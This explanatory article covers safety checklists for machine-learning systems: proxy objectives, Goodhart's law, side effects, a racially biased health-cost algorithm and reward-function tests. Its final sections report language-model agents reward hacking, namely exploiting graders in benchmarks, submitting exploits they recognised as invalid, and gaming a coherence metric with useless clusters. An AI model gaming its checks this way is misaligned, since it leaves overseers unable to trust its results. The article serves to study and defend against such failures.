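# Design checklists for safe machine-learning systems: objectives, exploration and data representativeness

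## What are the three questions, and where do they come from?

A machine-learning system is a computer program whose behaviour comes mostly from data rather than from rules a programmer writes. This makes it useful for jobs nobody can write rules for, but it also means its makers cannot read through the rules before they switch it on. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, points out that nobody can yet give guarantees for modern machine learning similar to those in aircraft engineering. Aircraft engineers can validate a design and show that its chance of failure is extremely low.

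Checklists for designers are one response to that gap. Google's 2019 white paper on AI policy, *Perspectives on Issues in AI Governance*, includes a short checklist for preventing accidents. Its three questions cover the goal that developers set, the actions available to the system and the data it learns from.

### How a system learns

A robot that cleans an office has to tell a dirty floor from a clean one. Its makers can teach it this by collecting several thousand photographs of floors and having a person label each one "dirty" or "clean". The robot's model is a mathematical formula with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. It takes a photograph and outputs a score between 0 for clean and 1 for dirty. At first the parameters are random, so the scores are useless. The training program compares each score with the human label, makes small changes to the parameters to bring the two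 closer, and repeats this with the next photographs.

"Closer" needs a definition, and the objective function supplies it. This is the quantity that training makes as small, or as large, as possible. For the floor photographs it could be the average error:

$$L(\theta)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell\big(f_\theta(x_i),\,y_i\big)$$

Here $x_i$ is a photograph, $y_i$ its label, $f_\theta$ the model with parameters $\theta$, and $\ell$ a penalty that grows as the score moves away from the label. The sum can reflect what the developers care about only through the penalty or the photographs. If none of the $n$ photographs shows a carpet, the sum doesn't measure how well the model handles carpets.

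Once the robot has recognised a dirty floor, it still has to choose the movements to clean it, and nobody can label the correct movement for every second of a shift. Reinforcement learning uses a reward instead of labels. The robot acts, receives a number, and adjusts its behaviour to get more reward. The objective is now the expected total reward over the shift, $\mathbb{E}[r_1+r_2+\dots+r_T]$, where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$.

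A reward shows how well an action turned out but not which action would have been better, so the robot has to experiment. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) describes this exploration as taking actions that do not look ideal on current information but help the system learn about its environment. The robot's behaviour also determines what data it gets, so if it never enters the kitchen, it learns nothing about kitchens. Mistakes also matter more, because a wrong movement can break something, while a wrong guess about a photograph during training does no harm.

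### The wording of Box 7

The questions stand in a boxed list, Box 7, in the white paper's chapter on safety.

Google gives two reasons for asking **"Is the objective function appropriate?"** First, developers often cannot measure the outcome they want in real time, or at all, so they optimise a measurable proxy, and the result depends on how well the proxy tracks that outcome. Second, an objective may leave out too much of a complicated environment, so that optimising it causes side effects or defeats its purpose. Google's example is a cleaning robot set to remove visible dirt as fast as possible, which could satisfy that objective by hiding the dirt under the carpet or throwing away every dirty object in sight.

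**"Has the exploration space been sufficiently constrained?"** Box 7 doesn't define "exploration space", but in context it fairly clearly means the set of actions or solutions that a system is able and allowed to try. AI systems sometimes find better solutions than people do because they have no assumptions about how a job is normally done. For the same reason, they may propose something that any person would immediately rule out. A robot barista told to deliver coffee as fast as possible might throw the cup. Google advises starting in simulation, where developers can watch for such ideas and add restrictions before the robot serves customers.

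**"Does the model's training reflect the current real world?"** The training data may miss something important from the start, or the world may change after the developers collect the data. Google therefore considers it part of due diligence to examine the origin and quality of the data closely and adjust for any shortfall. For example, an office robot trained on photographs of linoleum floors would have outdated data once the company laid carpet.

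The barista is a slightly odd example because throwing the cup is at least as much a failure of the objective. The reward didn't require the drink to still be in the cup on arrival. Either a better reward that removed the incentive to throw or a limit on arm speed that made throwing impossible would protect the customer. The questions therefore overlap, and a team that assigns each hazard to only one of them could waste time arguing about which one to choose.

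### Sorting accidents by stage

Google introduces the list with the principle of classifying accidents "according to where in the process things went wrong". An endnote cites a 2018 article by Pedro Ortega and colleagues for a fuller account. Amodei and colleagues, who worked at Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley, had used the same phrase in 2016.

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" defines an accident as a case in which a designer had an objective or task in mind and the resulting system did something harmful and unexpected. It classifies accidents by the stage at which the trouble began. The designer may have written down the wrong objective. The designer may also have had the right objective, or at least a way of evaluating it, but checking against it often was impractical. In the third case, the objective was fine but the learning went wrong because of poor data, too simple a model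 or a dangerous experiment. This classification is useful because the stage suggests what to repair. For example, if a robot fails because it was trained in a building unlike the one where it works, changing its reward will not fix the problem.

Amodei and colleagues placed five research problems within these stages and illustrated each with a cleaning robot. In *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion*, Google's announcement of the paper, Olah (2016) called the problems "minor issues today" that would matter for future systems.

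| Problem in Amodei and colleagues | What the cleaning robot might do | Matching question in Box 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Negative side effects | Knock over a vase because that way is faster | Objective function |
| Reward hacking | Cover a mess with something it cannot see through | Objective function |
| Scalable oversight | Throw out a stray phone, because it can seldom ask whether anyone has lost one | None of its own |
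| Safe exploration | Put a wet mop in an electrical outlet | Exploration space |
| Distributional shift | Use office cleaning strategies on a factory floor | Training and the real world |

The match is inexact in places. In 2016, safe exploration was about harm that a system does while it is still learning. Google's version is broader because it covers any solution the system might settle on, such as throwing the cup, which the barista could do as easily on its thousandth day as on its first.

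The question about training data is narrower than the 2016 problem it comes from. Amodei and colleagues wanted a system that performs well in unfamiliar conditions and can also detect when it is performing badly, so that it can act cautiously or ask for help. Google asks only whether the training data matches the real world. A team could truthfully answer yes and still have a robot that, like one in the 2016 paper, tries to wash an office pet with soap because it has never seen a pet before.

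Scalable oversight is the problem that the three questions cover only in part. It arises when the true objective takes too much time or effort to check often. The office robot's true objective might be how happy a user would be after inspecting its work for several hours. Nobody can do that for every training example, so training has to rely on signals that are easy to check, such as whether any dirt is visible on the floor. Amodei and colleagues discuss the same signal, as well as a mess under the rug, so Box 7's example seems closely related to theirs. Google's question about the objective covers the cause of the problem, which is the use of a proxy for something that can't be measured every time. It leaves out the remedy, which requires deciding who will make the slower check, how often, and on which cases.

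### Specification, robustness and assurance

The 2018 article in Google's endnote divides the field differently. Ortega and Vishal Maini wrote it as the first post on a blog by safety researchers at DeepMind, Google's sister laboratory. The blog's announcement, *New DeepMind AI Safety Research Blog*, includes their caveat that their views would "inevitably evolve over time".

Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman (2020), in *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI*, explain the three categories with a robot vacuum cleaner, near enough to the office robot:

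- A *specification* problem is a gap between the goal that the designers intended and the behaviour that optimisation produces. The vacuum earns reward for collecting dirt, so it punctures its own bag and collects the same dirt for ever.
- A *robustness* problem is unsafe behaviour after some disturbance. The vacuum meets a vase, which its training data did not include, and breaks it.
- *Assurance* concerns whether people can understand the system and keep control of it, for instance by turning it off safely.

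An earlier DeepMind paper, co-written by Ortega, separates specification from robustness. In *AI Safety Gridworlds*, Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017) built small simulated worlds and scored each learning system on two functions, a reward that the system could observe and a hidden performance function that measured compliance with the behaviour the designers wanted. A problem is one of specification if the two functions differ, and one of robustness if they coincide and the system still behaves badly. Neither of the two reinforcement-learning systems tested, A2C and Rainbow, solved the worlds satisfactorily. On this division, Google's question about the objective belongs to specification, and the other two mostly to robustness.

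None of the questions in Box 7 covers assurance. Parts of it appear in the white paper's chapters on explanation and human oversight and in a list of safeguards for Google's data-centre cooling system, but anyone who reads only the box will miss them. DeepMind has since given assurance serious attention. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) includes monitoring and access control as protections that can limit harm even when the model itself has gone wrong.

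Raji and Dobbe (2024), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*, object to tracing accidents to a technical stage. One of their cases is the Uber test car that killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the operator had been watching a phone during the trip and that managers could review operators' behaviour afterwards but "rarely did so". It blamed the company's "inadequate safety culture". The software also failed to identify a pedestrian outside a crosswalk, which seems to fall under the question about training data, but a team could answer all three of Google's questions well and still supervise its tests this poorly.

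Their medical case is a weaker objection to the list. The M. D. Anderson Cancer Center in Houston spent $62 million over five years on a version of IBM's Watson meant to advise on cancer treatment. Because privacy law prevented the use of patient records, the system was trained on official guidelines and journal articles. Then regulators approved a new drug based on results from 55 patients, four of them with lung cancer, and doctors revised the lung-cancer guidelines. Those four cases were not enough to change Watson's recommendations. Raji and Dobbe treat this as a failure of scalable oversight, the problem for which Box 7 has no question. But a team that took Google's questions seriously would have had two chances to catch it, first when considering whether guidelines and articles could substitute for patient records, and again when considering whether medical practice had changed.

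### The two security questions

Box 7 has a second, shorter list for harm that someone causes on purpose. Google groups these problems by "attack vector", the route by which an attacker gets in. Separating the lists makes sense because an accident can be traced to a mistake at some stage of design, while an attacker looks for the easiest opening, which a designer can leave without making any obvious mistake.

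The question "Can the risk of data poisoning be mitigated?" concerns attackers who corrupt the data a system learns from. Google considers the risk greatest for systems that keep learning after release. If the office robot learned from users' feedback every evening, a prankster could teach it that coffee stains are clean.

The question "Has the AI system been adversarially tested?" is about whether anyone has tried to break the system before an enemy does. People can play the attacker, or developers can use one neural network to generate deceptive inputs and another to detect them. Developers then fix the weaknesses they find and closely monitor any they cannot fix.

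The division between the two lists is partly for convenience. Leike and colleagues group adversaries with distributional shift because both expose a system to conditions its training did not prepare it for. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), a survey of systems that act on a user's behalf, separates safety from security because the defences differ.

### A policy paper, with a policy paper's purpose

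In the white paper, Google asks governments and civil society for guidance in five areas (explainability, fairness, safety, human–AI collaboration and liability). It argues that self-regulation and co-regulation, within existing sector rules, will be enough in the vast majority of cases. According to Biometric Update's *White paper lays out Google position on government involvement in AI*, co-author Charina Chou told *Wired* that the aim was to work out what types of questions policymakers need to answer. Sandra Wachter of the Oxford Internet Institute called the paper "a good initial list" but saw a gap in how to govern the items on it.

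Google recommends that researchers from industry, government and universities agree on basic safety workflows and documents for particular uses, modelled on those in airline maintenance. These should be enough to show that a developer carried out its checks with due diligence. Google also proposes safety marks like the CE mark on electrical goods in Europe. Developers would mostly assess their own systems, and existing sector regulators could demand the paperwork and run independent checks if concerns arose. Google makes an exception for some sectors, such as medical devices.

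Box 7 offers the questions as examples of "key considerations", not as an engineering standard. It sets no threshold for a passing answer, prescribes no test, and doesn't say who should answer. "Sufficiently constrained" could mean that a team used a simulator and ran six months of trials, or only that it held a meeting. A company that prefers self-assessment has an obvious interest in questions it can answer for itself, though that is no reason to think the questions are bad. Binding rules now cover some of the same issues.

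There is little sign that Google still promotes the three questions as a set. Google referred to the white paper in later recommendations on regulating AI, but its policy page, *Our views on AI Policy*, now features a progress report from February 2026 and does not name the white paper. For its own development work, Google describes a four-phase "AI Responsibility Lifecycle" that runs from early research to monitoring after launch.

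The question about training data has lasted best. Google's *Responsible AI 实践*, a bilingual page of advice for developers, includes the question of whether the data represents both the users and the real-world setting. Its examples of mismatches are data from senior citizens alone for a product meant for all ages, and data from the summer alone for a product used all year. The page also lists the objective function as one thing to adjust when a model performs worse in service than in training.

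Researchers still work from the older problems. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* lists specification, robustness, safe exploration and scalable oversight. Google's questions don't cover the last of these. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) reuses the 2017 gridworlds with agents built on language models. In one of them, the agent has to water tomatoes but can use a bucket to make every plant look watered.

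## How can pursuing a stated objective do harm?

A system can score very well on its objective function and still do harm. Google worried that the objective may rely on a poor proxy or leave out something that matters. It may also average over all cases, so that many small successes hide a few disasters. One objective can have all three faults, and each needs a different repair.

### When the proxy and the goal come apart

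In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart wrote that an observed statistical regularity tends to collapse once someone uses it for control. People usually shorten this to say that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. "Goodhart's law" now covers several different problems, and *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four of them. In their account, a regulator (any person or organisation trying to steer something) has a goal but cannot observe it fully, so it selects for high values of a measure instead.

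The simplest variant of Goodhart's law is *regressional*. No proxy is exact, so choosing the highest-scoring options also favours those the proxy overrates. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of drafting a basketball team on height alone. Height correlates with ability, but the tallest candidates will usually not be the best players.

It is easy to work out the size of the effect in a simple case. A team tests many designs, and each design's score $M$ is its true value $G$ plus a measurement error $e$. The value and the error are independent, with mean zero and equal variance, and the winning design scores 4. If they also have the same distribution (for example, if both follow the normal bell curve), the score gives no clue about which of them contributed more. Their expected contributions must then be equal, and they add up to 4:

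$$\mathbb{E}[G\mid M=4]=\mathbb{E}[e\mid M=4]=\tfrac{4}{2}=2$$

So the team should expect the winner to be worth about half its score. Equal variance alone does not guarantee this result. If every design were worth either −1 or +1, with even odds, and the error were normal with variance 1, a design that scored 4 could be worth at most 1.

When both quantities are normal but their variances differ, the discount depends on how noisy the test is:

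$$\mathbb{E}[G\mid M=m]=\frac{\sigma_G^2}{\sigma_G^2+\sigma_e^2}\,m$$

Manheim and Garrabrant say that nobody can avoid this effect, while *Embedded Agency* calls it the easiest form to beat, because Bayes' rule supplies the right discount. Both can be true, because the discount corrects the team's expectations without improving the test. If the test is equally noisy for every design, the discount doesn't change the ranking, so the team builds the same design but expects less from it. The ranking can change if the team has measured some designs more precisely. A design that scores 3 on a test with a third of the error variance has an expected value of 2.25, so it is a better choice than the one that scored 4.

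In the *extremal* variant, the proxy works in the ordinary range but fails at the extremes, which is where optimisation leads. One cause is a model that is too simple, such as a straight line fitted to the flat part of a curve. Another is that conditions differ at the extremes. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of an instrument that reads too low in winds stronger than it was designed for, so its highest readings no longer have the same relation to wind damage.

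*AutoResearch at Production Scale* (2026) describes what seems to be an industrial case of this kind of harm. An AI agent was running experiments on a system that sorts items into a hierarchy of clusters, and one of its targets was coherence, roughly how well the items in a cluster belong together. The agent raised coherence by creating more and finer clusters, until the deep levels of the hierarchy had collapsed into single-item clusters, which are perfectly coherent but useless. The engineers limited the number of levels and added a measure of usability. Even so, none of 15 runs, totaling more than 150 iterations, met all three usability criteria at once.

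*Causal* failures happen because acting on a relationship can change it. A company might use an accurate model of wind speeds to decide where to put windmills, then build so many that they slow the wind. Manheim and Garrabrant also describe a teacher whose students take two tests with correlated scores. If the teacher trains general test-taking skill, scores on both may rise, but a student's score on one test will then be a weaker predictor of their score on the other.

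The *adversarial* variant involves other people with goals of their own. In the usual story, which Manheim and Garrabrant call "supposed", British authorities in India offered a reward for dead cobras, and some people bred cobras to collect it. *Robustness to fundamental uncertainty in AGI alignment* (2018) gives a similar example, supported by a historian's work. The French administration in Hanoi paid a bounty for rat tails, and rat catchers cut off the tails and released the rats so that they could breed.

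The essay *Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* objects that "adversarial" is too broad to be very useful and that the regressional variant doesn't feel like what Goodhart was talking about. The second objection seems right, since a higher score still means a better design in the worked example. The categories are most useful for choosing a repair. Discounting the score deals with regressional error, an extremal failure requires data from the extremes, and a causal failure requires a small trial in which the team acts and then measures the goal again. An adversarial failure requires someone to check whether people are gaming the measure, for example by looking for live rats without tails when a bounty is paid per tail.

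### What the objective leaves out

An objective can also measure its target perfectly and still lead a system to damage something else, because it gives no weight to anything it doesn't mention. For example, a cleaning robot might knock over a vase if its objective covers only cleaning.

Suppose a factory's owners care about output $U$ and the condition $V$ of their machines, but their scheduling program maximises only $U$. The program would accept a change that raises $U$ by any amount $\delta > 0$, however much it lowers $V$. If the program maximised $U+V$, it would reject the change whenever $V$ fell by more than $\delta$.

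Such trades are common because most activities draw on the same time, money, space or energy. Suppose the factory has 100 hours of labour a week to divide between production and maintenance, and its output is ten times the square root of the production hours. It makes about 99.5 units with 99 hours of production and 100 units with all 100 hours, so the program cancels the last hour of maintenance to gain half a unit. The first hours moved out of maintenance might have been waste, but the program keeps moving hours as long as output rises, even when the gain is tiny and the loss severe.

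*Fundamental and Real-World Challenges in Economics* (2010) describes the same pattern in transport, logistics and production. Optimisation often removes redundancy, such as spare parts, which makes a system more vulnerable to disturbances, and the point of greatest efficiency is often close to the point where performance breaks down. According to *Extinction Risks from AI* (2024), Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell formalised this worry for AI systems by showing that leaving some human preferences out of a system's objective can be catastrophic once the system uses resources optimally.

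An objective can safely leave some things out. An office robot's objective can ignore the colour of the walls, for example, because repainting them wouldn't help the robot clean any faster. Designers need to consider only the things that a system can affect and that it could score better by changing, though that is still a long list for a robot in a busy building.

Designers can fix this by adding the missing variable to the objective, either as a weighted term or as a limit. In the factory, the owners could require at least ten hours of maintenance a week. The program would then schedule exactly ten, because an eleventh hour would not improve its score. The owners must therefore set the limit at a level they would be content with every week, not one they would tolerate only in an emergency.

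### Rare errors that do great harm

The training formula for the floor photographs minimised the average error. In *Engineering Safety in Machine Learning* (2016), Kush Varshney, a researcher at IBM, questions whether this is enough when mistakes can hurt people. Varshney borrows a definition from other branches of engineering, in which safety means reducing both the risk and the uncertainty of harmful events. An unwanted outcome counts as a harm only if its severity exceeds some threshold. Risk is the expected severity when the probabilities of the outcomes are known, and uncertainty means that those probabilities are unknown or only partly known.

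Ordinary training addresses only part of the risk and does not address the uncertainty. The penalty it gives an error may have little to do with injury or loss of life. In *On the Safety of Machine Learning*, Varshney and Alemzadeh (2016) conclude that minimising average error is "not always a sufficient objective".

Two imaginary models show how badly the average can mislead. Model A makes an error in 1% of cases, and each error does 1 unit of harm. Model B makes an error in only 0.5% of cases, but a tenth of its errors do 100 units of harm and the rest do 1. Over 10,000 cases, the expected totals are:

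| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Errors | 100 | 50 |
| Errors that do 1 unit of harm | 100 | 45 |
| Errors that do 100 units of harm | 0 | 5 |
| Total harm | 100 | 545 |

Model B makes half as many errors as model A but does more than five times as much harm. An objective that only counts errors would select B, but weighting each error by its harm would select A.

Weighting helps only if the severe errors appear in the data. Model B makes one severe error in every 2,000 cases on average, so a test on 1,000 cases has about a 61% chance of containing none. A team that saw none would probably conclude that B was the safer model, even with the right weights. The team would need about 6,000 cases for a 95% chance of seeing at least one.

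Varshney raises a related problem with small numbers. A theorem about average error over endless cases gives little comfort if a hospital will use the model on a handful of patients. For such a use, he argues, the maximum error matters more than the average. His suggestion resembles the safety margin on a bridge. The team lists the conditions $\theta$ that the model might face, compares its risk in each with the lowest risk achievable there, and chooses the model whose largest shortfall is smallest:

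$$\min_h\,\max_\theta\,\big(R(h,\theta)-R^*(\theta)\big)$$

Here $R(h,\theta)$ is the risk of model $h$ under conditions $\theta$, and $R^*(\theta)$ is the lowest risk any model could achieve if the conditions were known. The method can make the model worse in ordinary conditions by guarding against an unlikely one, and it depends on someone having thought of that unlikely condition.

Varshney reserves this treatment for what he calls Type A applications, such as medical diagnosis, lending and prison sentencing. He considers average error good enough for Type B applications, where the stakes are low and data is plentiful, such as choosing how far to compress a video. He also counts a web portal's choice of top news story as Type B, which is debatable, since one choice can reach millions of readers.

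### The algorithm that predicted cost instead of need

A well-known case from American health care involves a proxy that passed the obvious tests. Hospitals and insurers run programmes that give people with complex illnesses extra nursing attention and appointments. Places are expensive, so many organisations use commercial software to decide who should be offered one. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) studied one widely used algorithm.

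Obermeyer and colleagues used a large academic hospital's records from 2013 to 2015, which covered 6,079 patients who identified as Black and 43,539 who identified as White. The hospital automatically identified patients for its programme if their risk score was above the 97th percentile, and asked doctors to consider anyone above the 55th. Outside researchers seldom see how a commercial algorithm works, but this team had the algorithm's inputs, scores and objective function, and could compare the scores with patients' later diagnoses and laboratory results.

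The algorithm did not use race. It used a year of insurance claims to predict each patient's total medical costs for the following year. Its predictions were about equally accurate for Black and White patients, so checking it against its own objective would have revealed little wrong. At the median score, actual costs averaged $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for White patients.

The researchers then compared the scores with patients' health. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, 26.3% more than the average of 3.8 for White patients. Care for Black patients cost $1,801 less a year than care for White patients with the same number of conditions. Lack of insurance couldn't explain this gap because all the patients were insured. Other possible explanations discussed in the paper include transport, demands from work and childcare, discrimination,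 and distrust of the health system.

Cost therefore depended on access to care as well as on need. Manheim and Garrabrant discuss this kind of case, in which a measure has an extra cause that nobody has accounted for. The resulting error is worse than the random error in the worked example because it doesn't cancel out over many patients. It pushed one group's scores down year after year.

Obermeyer and colleagues estimated the effect of this in more than one way. In the first, a simulation, they replaced healthier White patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it until the gap in health closed. This raised the Black share of patients above the 97th percentile from 17.7% to 46.5%. The 46.5% figure is a benchmark that no working algorithm achieved.

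The second test was closer to something a developer could do. The researchers trained new models on the hospital's data, changing only the quantity each model predicted. When the model predicted total cost, 14.1% of the patients in its highest-risk group were Black. This share rose to 21.0% when the model predicted avoidable costs, meaning those from emergency visits and hospital stays, and to 26.7% when it predicted active chronic conditions. However, the chronic-conditions model was worse at identifying high-cost patients. Its highest-risk group accounted for 12.1% of all costs, compared with 16.5% for the total-cost model.

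Human review did little to correct the problem. Of the patients who joined the programme, 19.2% were Black, compared with the 18.3% expected from choosing at random among patients with similar scores.

The manufacturer repeated the analysis on its own data from about 3.7 million patients and confirmed the result. Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. The researchers and the company then tried a target that combined predicted health with predicted cost and left the rest of the method unchanged. The excess fell by 84%, to 7,758.

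These figures describe one product in the mid-2010s and are no guide to how today's tools perform. New York's financial and health regulators reacted quickly, writing to UnitedHealth Group about the product, Impact Pro, on 25 October 2019, Government Technology reported. They called on the company to show that the product was not discriminatory or stop using it. The company replied, correctly, that the researchers had found its cost model highly predictive of cost, but this didn't answer the criticism. Its better point, reported in the Star Tribune's *Regulators probe racial bias with UnitedHealth algorithm*, was that the product also used more than 600 clinical measures to find gaps in patients' care.

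Researchers have since turned the finding into checks that a team can make earlier. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models and its pilot application* includes the question of whether the prediction target is an appropriate proxy for patients' outcomes or needs. This is similar to Google's question about the objective, but a hospital would know what to look up. *AI and the Reproduction of Health Inequity* proposes a pre-release audit of what the target measures "and for whom". The words "for whom" matter because, as *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* points out, cost would have passed a conventional validity test as a reliable measure of the use of care. Such checks don't necessarily need much data. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care* tests a method for finding distorted targets on a sample of 1,024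 patients, 3% of the data available.

### Is every usable objective a proxy?

Replacing cost with chronic conditions still leaves a proxy, because the programme is meant to help people and the sickest patients are not always the ones it can help most. *Comparing Alternative Approaches to Care Management Prioritization* followed people on Medicaid, the American public insurance for those on low incomes. Outreach that prioritised patients with the greatest predicted benefit led to meaningfully fewer acute care visits than outreach based on predicted risk. Predicted benefit is also an estimate, and fewer hospital visits are only one way a patient's life can improve.

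This suggests an objection to Google's question. *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) starts from the view that any metric is a proxy for what people care about. If so, and if an appropriate objective must capture what people care about, an honest team would always have to answer no, and asking the question would be pointless.

The reply is that a proxy doesn't have to be perfect. It has to hold up under the optimisation that the system will apply to it. In one case this is easy to prove. Suppose the measure $M$ is never wrong by more than $b$ for any design the system could choose. Let $s$ be the design with the highest measured value and $s^*$ the one that is truly best. Then

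$$G(s)\;\ge\; M(s)-b\;\ge\; M(s^*)-b\;\ge\; G(s^*)-2b$$

The system's choice falls short of the best by at most $2b$, however hard it searches. If $b$ is small enough for the purpose, the team can answer yes even though its objective is a proxy.

It is hard to know $b$. The proof requires a known limit on the error everywhere, but tests usually show only that the error is small on the examples tested. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) warns that such an error may be much larger for the behaviour that optimisation finds.

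Without such a limit, the effect of further optimisation depends heavily on how common very large errors are. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove that the tail of the error's distribution determines this effect. They call Goodhart's law weak when excessive optimisation is merely useless for the true goal, and strong when it does harm. The law is more likely to hold when the tail is long. A later formal paper, *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025), drops the assumption that the error is independent of the goal.

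The earlier example shows why tails matter. If the true value and the error are both normal with variance 1, the best-scoring of ten designs will score about 2.2 on average and be worth about 1.1. The best-scoring of a million will score about 6.9 and be worth about 3.4. The larger search inflates the score more, but it still finds a better design. If the error instead has a long tail, a few designs will get enormously inflated scores by luck. The winner among a million is then likely to be one of these, and it may be worth little more than a design picked at random. A team could therefore use this test to choose among ten designs, but should not trust it to choose among a million generated by a program.

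The reply seems right but incomplete. The health-care algorithm caused harm without being pushed to an extreme, because hospitals ranked patients by a score that was wrong for one group at ordinary values as well as high ones. So a team also has to check whether the proxy tracks the outcome equally well for everyone it will affect. But a team can't measure how well a proxy tracks an outcome that nobody has recorded, as is usually the case with an omitted variable.

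*The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* recommends using a slate of metrics instead of one. This makes some failures easier to see, as usability did for the tiny clusters, but it does not remove the problem. Manheim and Garrabrant expect several metrics to behave much like one. For example, if a program maximises a weighted sum of five measures, that sum is its objective and is still a proxy.

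An answer of yes can also stop being true even if the objective stays the same. If the team with ten hand-made designs buys a program that generates a million, it has to ask the question again.

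## How can a team test an objective before relying on it?

A team can find many faults in an objective on paper, before training anything. Other faults appear only when a program optimises the objective hard. Sometimes a model learns the wrong goal even though the objective is fine, and the team has to test the model itself to find this out.

### Checks on paper

In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021), Knox, Allievi and colleagues devised eight sanity checks for reward functions and applied them to 19 published papers on reinforcement learning for self-driving cars. They studied ten of the papers closely, usually writing to the researchers for details.

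A team can test an objective by scoring two outcomes and checking that the better one scores higher. Suppose a car earns 1 point for every metre it travels and loses 100 points for a crash. A car that crashes after 200 metres scores 200 − 100 = 100, while a car that never leaves its parking space scores 0. Almost anyone would prefer the parked car, so this objective ranks the two outcomes wrongly, and a better learning algorithm would not fix that. Knox and colleagues were able to make a similar comparison for nine reward functions, using a drive that ends in a crash halfway to its destination. Seven of the nine gave the crash a higher score than staying parked.

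Raising the penalty to 201 points would put the two drives in the right order, but it wouldn't make the objective safe. At one point per metre, a car that covers $N$ metres between crashes earns $N-P$ points per crash, where $P$ is the penalty. Parking earns nothing, so driving scores higher whenever $N$ is greater than $P$. With a 201-point penalty, a car that crashes every 202 metres would still score higher than a parked one. A team that would tolerate at most one crash in 500,000 kilometres would need a penalty of 500 million points.

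Knox and colleagues calculated this break-even distance for the same nine reward functions and compared it with American accident figures. None of them required safer driving than their rough estimate for a drunk 16- or 17-year-old. Even under the strictest, driving would score higher than parking for a car that crashed 2,000 times as often as the drunk teenager. (One of the nine came from a racing game, so real-world standards don't apply to it.)

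Knox and colleagues acknowledge that if a car can't yet drive well, a huge penalty can teach it never to move. They suggest starting with a car that already drives fairly well, or starting with a smaller penalty and raising it to its true value during training.

| Check | What the team looks for | Result for the driving papers |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe reward shaping | Points for a way of driving, such as keeping to the centre of the lane, instead of for results | 13 of 19 papers used shaping, and 2 more arguably did |
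| Preference order | Two behaviours that people and the objective rank differently | 7 of 9 scored a crash above staying parked |
| Risk tolerance | The crash rate at which driving and parking score the same | 0 of 9 were stricter than the drunk teenager |
| Learnable loopholes | Bad behaviour that raises a trained system's score | No blatant cases, but one car always tried to stay in the centre of the track |
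| Missing attributes | Results that matter but don't affect the score, such as passengers' comfort | No count |
| Redundant attributes | One result that counts twice, such as car damage under both "collisions" and "repair costs" | No count |
| Trial-and-error design | Weights that designers adjusted until the trained system looked good | 8 of the 8 teams that described their process |
| Incomplete description | Missing details, such as when a drive ends | 9 of 10 papers |

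Failing any of the first four checks means that the reward function has a fault. The other four give warnings.

Reward shaping can discourage safe driving even when the extra points are for things good drivers usually do. The reward function in one paper penalised changing lanes, which would discourage a car from moving away from a pedestrian who was behaving unpredictably. Knox and colleagues found no spectacular loopholes, perhaps because designers had noticed them through trial and error and adjusted the weights. But the adjusted weights may suit only the conditions the designers watched, and Knox and colleagues suspect that designers then train the final system for longer than any trial version.

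These were research projects from 2021 or earlier, so the counts can't be used to judge the cars now on the road. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) found no other comprehensive method for validating driving rewards, but objected that checking by hand for unintended incentives is impractical in a task as complicated as driving. That objection is fair for loopholes but less so for the crash comparison, which takes a few minutes.

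### Ranking behaviours by hand

A team can extend the crash comparison to a longer list. It describes several behaviours, including some bad ones, and the people affected rank them from best to worst. Only then does the team calculate the objective's scores, so that the numbers can't influence the ranking. Here is an example for a 400-metre trip, with the same points as before:

| Behaviour | People's rank | Objective's score |
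|---|---|---|
| Arrive safely | 1 | 400 |
| Pull over after 150 metres because of fog | 2 | 150 |
| Stay parked | 3 | 0 |
| Arrive after running a red light | 4 | 400 |
| Crash after 200 metres | 5 | 100 |

Five behaviours make ten pairs. The objective ranks six of them as the people did, reverses three and ties one. The four errors also show what to fix. Three involve the red light, which the objective ignores, so the team has to add traffic law to it. The fourth is the pair of the parked car and the crash, where the penalty is too small.

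Passengers, cyclists and the car's manufacturer may rank the car's possible behaviours differently. Learning this before training is better, because any set of weights will favour somebody's ranking. The main limitation of ranking is that people can rank only behaviours somebody has thought of.

### Letting an optimiser look for exploits

A team can run an optimiser on the objective in a simulator or an isolated copy of the system, where it can find behaviours that nobody thought of without causing harm. The team searches for high scores with at least as much optimisation effort as it expects in real use, then inspects the highest-scoring runs for anything that looks wrong.

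Knox and colleagues describe a way to check whether an objective has a suspected loophole. The team takes a run that shows the bad behaviour, changes it as little as possible to remove that behaviour, and scores both versions with the objective. If the original scores higher, the objective probably has a loophole. For example, a car that drives in circles to collect points for "progress" would lose points when the team straightened its route.

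Language-model agents, which can run programs and edit files, may exploit the software that grades them. Researchers can test for this by planting known weaknesses and recording which agents use them. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026) does this in 89 command-line tasks and detects each exploit automatically, so nobody has to judge afterwards whether an agent cheated. In *BAITBENCH* (2026), which planted shortcuts in small data-analysis tasks, judges classed 57.1% of runs by seven agents as reward hacking. Prompts about valid methods reduced this by only 6.2 percentage points, and agents often submitted exploits they had recognised as invalid. So a team that finds an exploit should fix the weakness rather than rely on telling agents not to use it.

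A search that finds no exploit is weaker evidence about an objective than one that succeeds, because a longer search or a more capable future model may still find an exploit.

### Keeping one measure out of training

The team also needs a measure of the true outcome that never influences training. In the health-care case, patients' later diagnoses and laboratory results provided this measure and revealed health needs that the cost predictions missed.

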